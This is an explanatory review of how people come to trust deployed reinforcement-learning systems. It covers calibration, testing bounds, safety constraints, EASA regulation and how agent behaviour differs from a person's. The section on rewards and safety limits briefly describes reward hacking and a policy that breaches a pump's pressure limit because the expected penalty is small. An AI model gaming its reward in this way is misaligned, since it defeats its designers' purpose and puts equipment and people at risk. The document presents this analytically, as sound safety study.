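# Trust in deployed reinforcement-learning systems and how their behaviour differs from human behaviour

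## Reinforcement learning and calibrated trust

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of training a computer system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The designers decide how to score outcomes rather than showing the system what to do. The system acts many times, and an algorithm shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. RL is best known for game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) also lists applications outside games that were already running when it was written, including the cooling of Google's data centres and part of J.P. Morgan's electronic trading.

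Someone has to decide how far to let a deployed reinforcement-learning system act without supervision. A system trained on outcomes can achieve good results by methods no person would have used, and the trained network doesn't come with a readable explanation of its choices. Together, these two facts may leave people unable to tell when to rely on the system. Testing whether they do requires a fairly exact idea of what reinforcement learning produces and what it would mean to trust the resulting system well.

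### The loop and the return

At each step, the learning system (the agent) receives information about the state of its surroundings (the environment) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The designers write a reward function, which is the rule for computing the reward from what happened, and need not specify the right action. The policy is the learned rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

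The total needs some care, because most designers want reward now to count for more than reward later. The usual objective is the expected discounted return:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible random outcomes when the agent follows its policy.

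Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 10 for putting a box on a shelf and 0 for anything else. The short route takes two steps, so the reward arrives at $t=1$, but one time in five the robot drops the box, which ends the run with no reward. The long route takes four steps and never fails. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the short route is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2 and the long route 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the best policy takes the long route. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the values are 6.4 and 5.12, so the best policy takes the short route and drops a fifth of the boxes. The designers didn't ask for this behaviour, but it follows from their choice of discount factor and a reward function that doesn't penalise drops.

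Early RL systems stored the policy as a table with a row for each state, so an engineer could look up what the system would do. Tables are unworkable when the states are Go positions or camera images, so deep RL uses a neural network instead. The network turns raw input into an action, or an estimate of an action's value, through layers of mathematical operations with adjustable numbers that can run into the billions. It can pick out useful features by itself. DQN, the DeepMind program that started the field, reached human level on some Atari games using only the screen and the score. A network also gives an answer for states that were not in its training. Whittlestone and colleagues note that AlphaGo, in its match against Lee Sedol, played positions that had never come up in training at least as well as a human expert.

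That last ability also makes trust difficult. A table has a visibly blank row for any state that never came up in training, but a network always produces an output, and its output for an unfamiliar situation has the same form as its output for a familiar one.

Developers now also use RL for part of the training of many language-model agents, which are chatbot-style models that carry out tasks over many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats such a model as a policy inside a sequence of decisions. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts older training from human feedback, which often scored each reply in isolation, with newer training that puts the model in a continuing loop with its environment. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure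 in which the action is the typed command "go south", the observation is a line about standing in front of a garden, and the reward comes once the command is complete, not word by word. The agent sees only descriptions of parts of the game world, and its objective is the formula above.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, gave the definition of trust that most later work on machines starts from. They define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. Earlier definitions had variously treated trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable or the state of vulnerability itself. To organise these, Lee and See borrowed a model from social psychology in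 which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the last step, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines it relative to a contract, an explicit statement of what someone is trusting the system to do and in what context. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust also requires that the person sees some risk, so on this account an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

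Their most useful idea is warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. They propose testing for it by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If it does not change, it was based on something else, perhaps an attractive interface. A person can therefore have unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system, which causes no problems until the system or its task changes.

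Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and under-trust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See describe a case of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call this second error "distrust", but "under-trust" is clearer because Jacovi and colleagues reserve "distrust" for an actual belief that the system may act against one's interests. The corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance and under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) define in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice, respectively.

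Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is right. It produces errors of commission, where a person follows a bad instruction, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Too much trust is one cause, but people can also defer to a machine because the task is hard. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), a harder task can lead people to depend on an automated aid even when they would judge better alone. Harder tasks also make the aid err more often, and if those errors are easy to see, people rely on it less. The difficulty of a task therefore does not by itself predict whether its supervisor will rely on the aid too much or too little.

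### Two ways of measuring trust

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it or by watching their behaviour. The standard questionnaire is the twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale, which now also has a three-item short form. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, reports that scores on both versions changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was. It also reports that the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system, which may differ from whether they actually do.

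Watching means recording what the person does with the controls. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists several signs that suit aviation: how long the operator leaves the automation running, whether they hand it a task unprompted, whether they follow its recommendations, how fast they respond to its alerts, and whether they override it. For a car or a robot, the simplest sign is how often the person takes over.

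People's stated trust in a system is, on average, only weakly correlated with how much they depend on it. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between the two and found a weighted average of 0.15, so stated trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six participants. A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also covered experiments that made the automation more reliable, in which trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

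Ranes and her co-authors, who work at a US Army laboratory, compared trust with the use of automation among seventeen Army aviators. The aviators performed four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could automate any of them at any moment. Neither their general inclination to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much automation they used. But they automated tracking and resource management more readily than communications, and they were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on when they reported a heavier workload. Raising the automation's reliability from 70% to 90% made no detectable difference to its use. This suggests that how much the aviators used the automation depended no more on its trustworthiness than on their reported trust, though a study of seventeen people in five-minute trials could easily miss a modest effect.

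A driving experiment had the opposite result. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car, first in sunshine and then in heavy rain, with slight swerves and money at stake. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.72 to 3.77, and manual takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32 per drive. Everyone drove the safe route first, which is a weakness, although the experimenters argue that growing familiarity should have raised trust on the second drive.

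These findings can all be true because Ebinger and colleagues compared the same people in two situations, while Patton's correlations compare people with one another. A rainstorm can lower every driver's ratings and make them all put their hands back on the wheel, even if drivers with higher ratings use the automation no more than other drivers do.

Trust ratings and behaviour differ partly because other factors also affect what people do. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when they trusted it highly and had low confidence in themselves, so a confident expert and a nervous novice may give the same trust rating but act differently. Convenience also matters. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts and weak mathematics in AI systems but still relied on them heavily, partly because of the social barriers to asking a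 human expert.

Behaviour is also an ambiguous measure of trust. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each step but also interrupted it more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Taken alone, the drop in approvals would suggest that trust rises with experience, and the increase in interruptions would suggest that it falls. These users have probably stopped checking everything and started watching for trouble, which neither count shows.

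More fundamentally, neither a high score nor frequent use shows that people relied on the system appropriately. Someone who accepts all the advice of a system that is right 95% of the time will seem trusting on the questionnaire and get good results without exercising any judgement. Raees and Papangelis therefore want researchers to measure whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Their search returned 729 results, including 22 papers that measured this objectively.

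### Calibration in each kind of situation

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See add the concepts of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole.

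Suppose a system succeeds at rate $p_k$ in situations of kind $k$, and a supervisor estimates that rate as $\hat{p}_k$. The supervisor's trust is calibrated when $\hat{p}_k = p_k$ for every kind. Being right only about the average over all kinds is a much weaker condition, because overestimates for some kinds of situation can cancel underestimates for others.

Jacovi and colleagues show why the difference matters with a classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern, and someone tells the user what the pattern is, the user can accept its answers on one sort of case and ignore them on the other. The classifier's accuracy has not changed, but the user now knows where its answers are correct. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct amounts to having that knowledge.

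The same point applies to a good policy under supervision. Suppose a policy succeeds in 99.5% of routine cases, which make up 90% of all cases, and in 54.5% of unusual cases, which make up the other 10%. Overall, it succeeds 95% of the time. The supervisor succeeds in 90% of cases, whether routine or unusual. The results of the possible arrangements over 10,000 cases are as follows.

| Who acts | Successes | Rate |
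|---|---|---|
| The supervisor, always | 9,000 | 90% |
| The policy, always | 8,955 + 545 = 9,500 | 95% |
| The supervisor in the 1,000 unusual cases, the policy elsewhere | 8,955 + 900 = 9,855 | 98.55% |
| The supervisor in 1,000 cases picked at random | 8,550 + 900 = 9,450 | 94.5% |
| The supervisor in 1,000 routine cases that merely look hard | 7,960 + 545 + 900 = 9,405 | 94.05% |

The supervisors in the third and last rows both take over a thousand cases, but the one in the last row gets worse results than no supervision at all. The benefit depends entirely on which cases the supervisor chooses. A takeover raises the chance of success by 35.5 percentage points in an unusual case and lowers it by 9.5 in a routine one, so intervening helps only if more than about 21% of takeovers are in unusual cases. Random selection achieves 10%, so a supervisor must be more than twice as good as chance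 at identifying unusual cases for intervening to help.

Knowing the policy's average success rate does not help with this. A supervisor who has correctly learned that the policy succeeds 95% of the time, and who knows their own rate is 90%, will sensibly never intervene, and will lose 355 successes in every 10,000 cases. Poor resolution has the same effect. A supervisor who estimates the policy's success rate at 95.5% in routine cases and 90.5% in unusual ones has the average and the order right, but both estimates are above their own 90%, so they never intervene.

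Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, turn this kind of loss into a general measure. They take the reward a team would have earned by following the best available opinion in every decision, subtract the reward it did earn, and call the difference the trust calibration distance. This standard is stricter than a supervisor could meet by knowing only the kind of case. They can calculate the distance only for past decisions whose outcomes are known, and they acknowledge that they use reliance as a stand-in for trust.

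The example is more favourable than reality in some respects. It treats every failure as equally bad and assumes that a person who takes over without warning does as well as one who was already in charge. If unusual cases are hard for people too, the gain from taking over shrinks. The bad rows of the table are still plausible. Patton notes that human operators often make the pair less accurate than the automation alone, because they fail to recognise its correct recommendations.

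Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust that could help a supervisor learn when to trust the policy. The first is a track record, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. After watching the policy handle 100 cases, the supervisor will have seen about five failures, nearly all of them in the ten or so unusual cases, and will still have to work out what those cases have in common. Tests before deployment can supply more failures, provided the test cases resemble the ones that come later. The second source is the reasoning itself, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. This works only if the supervisor understands how the system actually reaches its decisions and the process matches the supervisor's own idea of sound reasoning. A policy that succeeds by unfamiliar means may not match that idea, even when its workings are fully visible.

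## Why practitioners hesitate to deploy deep RL where mistakes are costly

A policy can build a track record only by acting, and the owners of expensive or dangerous equipment are reluctant to let an untried policy act. Some industries have hardly any record of deployed RL. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few studies of RL running in real industrial energy systems. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) found that RL designed to respect safety limits had been used in only some low-risk, localised power systems.

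Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine obstacles that set real systems apart from the simulated ones where RL had succeeded. The agent may have to learn from an old controller's logs, or from few trials on the real equipment. It may face a huge range of possible states and actions, safety limits, hidden or changing conditions, and rewards that are not clearly defined. It has to respond in time, the effects of its actions may be delayed, and its operators want explanations. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, built these obstacles into simulated control tasks so that researchers could measure how much each one harms a learning algorithm.

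Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, trace much of the present gap to two problems. The agent often can't interact enough with the real setting or a faithful simulator of it, and the setting often changes so much that the designers have to rework the system. Neither problem affected their example of a success, an agent that beat champion human drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo. It learned entirely in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and the physics and rules stayed much the same between races. Their survey concerns statistical problems, so its shorter list isn't evidence that the other obstacles have gone.

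### Exploration and simulators

An RL agent usually has to try an action to learn that it is bad. This exploration is harmless in a game, but real equipment seldom has a separate copy for training, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out, so the agent has to behave acceptably while it is still learning. It also learns slowly, because real systems produce less data. Researchers can run thousands of copies of a game at once, but a plant may have a single cooling system, and some systems allow only one decision an hour or even one every few months. Restricting the agent to cautious actions reduces the danger but leaves it with little data on what the other actions would do.

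An RL system that learns from people can run out of trials if its mistakes make them stop using it. Gazi and colleagues describe phone apps that use RL to decide when to send someone a health prompt. An app learns from how the person responds, but a run of badly timed prompts may lead them to delete it.

One alternative is to train on the old controller's logs. These rarely contain accidents, since a working plant avoids them, so they hold little information about the states that lead to one. They also cover only what the old controller tried. Iacoboaiea, Krolikowski and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *From Design to Deployment of Zero-touch Deep Reinforcement Learning WLANs*. At Huawei, they built an agent that assigns radio channels to the access points of large Wi-Fi networks. They had a long history of measurements from real networks, but the existing software changed the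 settings only once a day and chose from a narrow range. It is also hard to estimate from such records how well a new policy would perform, especially in medicine.

They therefore trained the agent in a simulator. Learning took more than a million interactions, or about eight hours of computing. On a live network, at one change every ten minutes, a million interactions would have taken 19 years, and many of the early ones would have given customers bad Wi-Fi.

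The team rejected detailed simulators that follow every packet of data and wrote a faster but less realistic one. It treats two access points as neighbours if the signal between them exceeds a threshold, which the team adjusted until the simulated interference resembled their measurements from real networks. Such simplifications are riskier in RL than in ordinary engineering calculations, because training searches for whatever scores well in the simulator and will tend to favour a harmful action if the simulator scores it highly.

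The Huawei team checked for this, though still only in simulation, by adding errors to the signal strengths that the trained agent received. Its performance held up over a wide range of errors, but underestimating interference hurt it more than overestimating did, so the team had reason to make the simulator err towards too much interference.

### Rewards and safety limits

Someone also has to write the reward function, and the owners of a system often don't know exactly what they want to optimise. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, owners tend to discover further requirements once an agent starts to optimise the first one. A manager who asks for lower energy bills might not realise that humidity matters until the policy has let it drift. Owners may also not write down the safety limits, because every human operator already knows them. The policy follows only what the designers put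 into its training, and some of the gaps lead to reward hacking, where the policy earns reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose.

A penalty for exceeding a safety limit may not be enough to keep a system within it. Suppose that running a pump above its rated pressure earns 10 extra units of reward but bursts the pump one time in 500, and that the designers set the penalty for a burst at 1,000. The expected penalty is only 2, so the policy that maximises expected reward runs the pump above its rated pressure. Any penalty above 5,000 would prevent this, but the designers need to know how often the pump bursts to calculate that figure, and they don't want to risk bursting pumps to find out.

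Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, notes that standard RL formulations do not directly enforce constraints of the kind that planners in logistics or energy take for granted. The usual remedy is to separate the limits from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^k(\pi) \le V_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$, $C^k(\pi)$ is the cost it accumulates under safety rule $k$, and $V_k$ is the most that the designers will tolerate. The pump now has its own limit, which saving energy cannot raise. But a limit on a total or an average still allows an occasional serious breach, unless the designers set it to zero. Some of the training methods that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues review also exceed the limits during training and meet them only afterwards, which is acceptable in a simulator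 but doesn't help anyone who has to train on the real pump.

### Variation between runs and changes after launch

Training the same algorithm twice on the same task can produce two different policies. The network starts from random numbers, and exploration is partly random. In RL the agent's own actions also determine what data it learns from, so a small early difference can lead one run into situations that never arise in the other. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite work by Henderson and others on how much results vary between RL set-ups. The published average for an algorithm may therefore not describe the particular network a buyer is offered. A retrained version with the same average score may also fail in different situations from the one it replaces.

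Even a fixed policy can perform worse over time because its environment changes. Motors wear, pipes clog and pumps lose efficiency, usually without a sensor to detect it. The agent then receives the same readings as before, but its actions have different effects. It may also have learned a shortcut, relying on a cue that predicted the right action during training but no longer does.

One defence is to prepare for the worst case. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, describe methods that look for the policy with the best result under the least favourable conditions in some set:

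$$\max_{\pi} \min_{U \in \mathcal{F}} J(\pi, U)$$

where $J(\pi, U)$ is the expected return of the policy under conditions $U$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of conditions that the designers consider possible. For a self-driving car, $\mathcal{F}$ might include rain and a faulty camera. The guarantee covers only what the designers thought to include. If they include a great deal, the policy tends to become too cautious to be useful.

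The other defence is to let the agent keep learning. But it then explores again, this time on customers or patients, and its policy soon differs from the one that passed the tests. Gazi and colleagues instead propose that people analyse the data between deployments and revise the system before each new one. They argue that some revision is unavoidable in digital health, because within a few years changes in technology can alter which measurements are available.

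### What owners and developers ask for

Most of these obstacles would remain even if the policy were as easy to read as a list of rules. Exploration would still cause damage, and pumps would still wear out. Only the demand for explanations is directly about opacity. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that a system's owners and operators need reassurance about what the controller is trying to do and insight into its failures, especially when it does the job in an unexpected way.

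Opacity makes the other obstacles harder to manage. When a hand-written controller fails, an engineer can often find the faulty rule, change it and argue that the rest of the program behaves as before. With a neural network, the engineer may be able to reproduce the failure, but the usual repair is more training. This can change behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault, so the owner has to test the new policy.

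*Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues, 2023) classified 357 posts about deployment on the programming forum Stack Overflow and found 31 kinds of difficulty. Most were mundane software problems, such as incompatible libraries, data in the wrong shape, or a saved agent that wouldn't load on another platform. The questions were still hard to answer, with a median wait of 22.6 hours for an accepted answer, compared with 8.8 hours for other questions about deep RL.

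The researchers also surveyed 21 people with deep RL experience, 13 of whom were researchers themselves. When asked what the list had missed, one respondent named the gap between the training and real environments, and another named changing conditions. A third said one of the biggest problems was explaining such issues to colleagues who knew little about RL.

The study is good evidence about what goes wrong during deployment but weak evidence about why many deployments never start, so it doesn't show that trust is a minor issue. People post on Stack Overflow when they have a specific technical question, which usually means that somebody has already decided to go ahead. A plant manager who turned the project down would have no such question.

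### What a clean test record proves

An owner who can't inspect the reasoning can still ask for tests. Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record of that length would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

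The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or about 0.1%. The record can't show whether the true rate is far lower, or even zero.

Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the policy acts. A controller that makes a decision every ten minutes makes 1,008 a week. If each decision counts as a trial, that rate means about one failure a week, which might be tolerable when choosing Wi-Fi channels but would not be when setting drug doses. Civil aviation has a much stricter target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

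The independence assumption is easily violated. If the 3,000 trials come from 30 days of operation, and the policy's success depends largely on each day's weather, the test is closer to 30 independent trials. With 30 trials, the bound is almost 10%.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose an awkward situation makes up one in every thousand real cases, and the test has the same mix. About three of 3,000 trials will involve that situation. If the policy passes all three, the bound on its failure rate there is 63%, so it could fail most of the time in that situation and still pass every trial in the test. A supervisor who needs to know when to take over learns almost nothing from the test about the situation where taking over might matter most. Testers can deliberately add more examples, but only if they know the situation exists.

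Finally, the record applies to only one policy. After retraining, the count restarts from zero unless there is some argument that the new network behaves like the old one. That argument would be much easier to make if the network's internals were readable.

### Reliability apart from average success

RL researchers usually report the mean return over many runs. But a factory needs a policy that works on every robot, and a policy with a high average can still fail every time on one of them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wanted evaluators to add other measures, such as the number of violations of each safety rule, a score for each part of the reward, and the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes.

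Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took this further for language-model agents. Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divided reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in all. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

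Their measure of consistent outcomes shows why an average success rate is not enough to judge an agent by. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency $\hat{p}$, its score for that task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time and still score differently. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1. Only the second agent's failures follow a pattern that people can work around, like those of the classifier that Jacovi and colleagues describe.

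Judging predictability by calibration alone can be similarly misleading. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

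Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, meaning how well a model's stated confidence indicates which results to check, generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

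The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They used only two sets of tasks, and another language model judged the safety violations. The four headings also apply to a controller for a pump or a robot, but the figures don't, because they describe agents that work through text and software tools.

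### How aviation regulators treat RL

Test flights cannot show that a system fails as rarely as once in a billion hours, so aviation regulators rely heavily on how the manufacturer developed it. For conventional software, engineers trace each requirement through to the code. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, accepts that this tracing does not work for software that learns. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, instead proposes "learning assurance", a set of planned steps to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work on new data.

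That issue sets out detailed objectives for supervised learning, where the system learns from labelled examples, and a first set for unsupervised learning, where the examples have no labels. It postpones RL. Even for supervised learning, EASA said it would at first refuse applications in the two most critical grades of aircraft systems, and it would accept unsupervised learning only in a low grade. One likely reason for the delay is that much of learning assurance concerns whether the training data are correct and representative. An RL agent generates its own data as it acts, so the assessor would also have to judge the simulator, the reward function and how the agent explores.

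EASA has since begun drafting guidance that covers RL. Its proposed rules of 2025, which respond to the EU's AI Act, cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave RL for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which does address RL, for ten weeks of comment. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors still listed the issue as "proposed". European manufacturers can therefore see roughly what the agency will expect of RL, but as of that September they had no finished guidance to follow.

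EASA also recognises that different people need different explanations. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need detail about a system's inner workings, while pilots and controllers need something brief enough to use in the moment. The agency does not expect every system to be fully explainable, and asks applicants to deal with the remaining risk by other means.

### Where deep RL already runs

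Despite this hesitation, deep RL is used outside the laboratory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) graded robotic uses from Level 0 (simulation only) through laboratory and field trials to Level 5 (a commercial product). Walking has advanced furthest, and companies such as ANYbotics and Boston Dynamics have built deep RL into the control of their commercial four-legged robots. Driving in cities was still confined to simulation or tightly restricted cases, and there were few examples of robots that learned how to interact with people.

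The pattern fits the two problems Gazi and colleagues identify. The physics of a leg on the ground is fairly stable and easy to simulate, so a policy can learn in simulation and transfer to the robot without further training. Pedestrians are hard to simulate, and developers may not train policies around real ones. A walking robot that falls over also does less damage than a car that misjudges a junction, so the harm from errors probably explains part of the difference too. The grades are rough, because many of the papers Tang and colleagues assessed described only a single real-world trial, and a high grade counts the same for an easy task as for a hard one.

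In business and industry, designers have often made deployment acceptable by restricting what the policy can do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that confirmed deployments with little data typically allow only a narrow and heavily constrained set of actions. One advertising system, for example, uses RL only to tune the settings of an existing bidding policy. This caution is understandable, since the survey notes that an under-trained bidding agent can lose millions within hours. The survey also found operators measuring safety as a rate, such as how often a video-compression controller exceeds its target for data use.

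### From advice to control

Google's data centres are the standard example of giving a policy control in stages. As Iacoboaiea and colleagues recount, DeepMind's first version of the cooling system only made recommendations, which the operators could follow or ignore. A later version controlled the cooling directly, but the operators could take back control at any time, and hand-written rules served as a backup. BCOOLER, a later system for cooling buildings, can also return control to the existing controller. The survey of economic uses treats the frequency of these handovers as a measure of safety.

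The first stage lets owners compare the policy's suggestions with their own judgement before they risk anything on it. EASA expects the aviation industry to follow much the same path. Its levels of AI begin with assistance, where a person takes every action, then move to joint work under full human oversight, and finally to systems that act on their own authority.

The record from the advisory stage has two gaps, however. It doesn't show what would have happened if the operators had followed the recommendations they rejected. It also covers mostly the states in which people normally keep the plant, because the operators filter the policy's actions. A policy in full control may move the plant into states where neither it nor the operators have much experience. The fallback has to handle those states, and it works only if a person or a monitoring system notices the trouble in time. This is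 easier in cooling, where controllers can take minutes over each decision, than in traffic, where a driver has a few seconds.

Huawei's network engineers gained confidence in the agent mostly from its results. The team spent months running it on working networks in week-long batches and compared it with a method that set the channels once a day from forecasts. On a campus network in Nanjing, with 30 access points and several thousand devices, the agent moved traffic from the busiest access points to quieter ones. Because traffic differs from week to week, the team compared periods with the same overall load. The agent still had an advantage because it could change the settings every ten minutes, while the other method could do so only once a day. Some of the gain may therefore come from frequent adjustment rather than RL.

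Iacoboaiea and colleagues also argue that engineers need understandable explanations before they will leave such an agent unattended on thousands of customers' networks. Yet under the heading of explainability, they present a map of how busy each access point was under the two methods. The map shows that the agent improved the network, but not why it chose one channel over another. Results of this kind can justify switching the agent on, but they don't help an engineer decide whether to override a particular choice.

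## What makes behaviour qualitatively different from a person's

An engineer deciding whether to override an agent's choice will probably start by comparing it with what a competent person would have done. This comparison is useful if the agent differs from a person only in being faster or more accurate, but it misleads if the agent works differently, because the agent may then act or fail in ways no person would.

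A system's behaviour is qualitatively different from a person's when it differs in the kind of action, aim or failure, and not only in the level of performance. Such a difference changes what a supervisor should expect. A weather forecaster who is right 90% of the time, when colleagues are right 80% of the time, differs from them in skill. A typist who uses two fingers differs in speed and style but produces the same letters. Their supervisors can still expect the usual sort of work, with fewer errors or a longer wait.

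### Three tests

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) models an observer who guesses what a robot is trying to achieve and then expects it to do whatever achieves that best:

$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{u} \hat{R}(u)$$

Here $u$ is a sequence of actions, $\hat{R}$ is the reward function that the observer attributes to the robot, and $\hat{u}$ is what the observer expects it to do. This forecast can fail in three ways, each of which suggests a test. The robot may stop acting competently when something changes, the observer may have guessed the wrong reward, or several sequences may do equally well and the robot may pick one that the observer would never have considered.

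- Change: if the task changes, does the agent respond as a person would?
- Aim: does the agent pursue the aim that a person watching it would infer?
- Foresight: could an informed person have foreseen its actions?

Some game-playing agents cope badly with changes to a task that people handle easily. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that agents' scores dropped sharply on simplified Atari games that gave people no trouble. Observers can also easily misjudge an agent's aim. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake on a small grid. One participant inferred that the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety.

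An action can make sense afterwards without having been foreseeable. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls behaviour explicable if it matches one of the plans a person would expect, and predictable if the actions so far leave few ways for it to continue. A supervisor who has to step in before a failure needs the behaviour to be predictable. Even efficient behaviour may be neither explicable nor predictable. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) points out that a robot's best plan can baffle someone who is mistaken about what the robot can do.

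The robot behaviour people prefer also depends on when they have to predict it. In a user study from *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), people who had seen none of a robot's actions preferred the robot with the optimal plan and called it "efficient" and "logical". People who had seen one or two actions tended to prefer a robot whose first actions indicated the rest of its plan, and some compared the optimal robot to "a dysfunctional computer".

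The foresight test applies to an informed person, meaning someone who knows the task well and has watched the agent at work. A beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's moves, but only because the grandmaster is more skilled. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol fails the test because expert commentators thought it was a mistake.

### A fast driver and a clumsy hand

A large enough difference in speed can become a difference in kind, because it can make actions worthwhile that people rule out. An automated driver that reacts in a tenth of a second but otherwise drives like a careful person differs only in speed. It passes all three tests: it slows down in rain, its aim is obviously to arrive without hitting anything, and passengers can tell when it is about to brake. But if the policy exploits its fast reactions by following two metres behind the car in front on a motorway, it is doing something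 that no careful person would do and that nearby drivers wouldn't expect.

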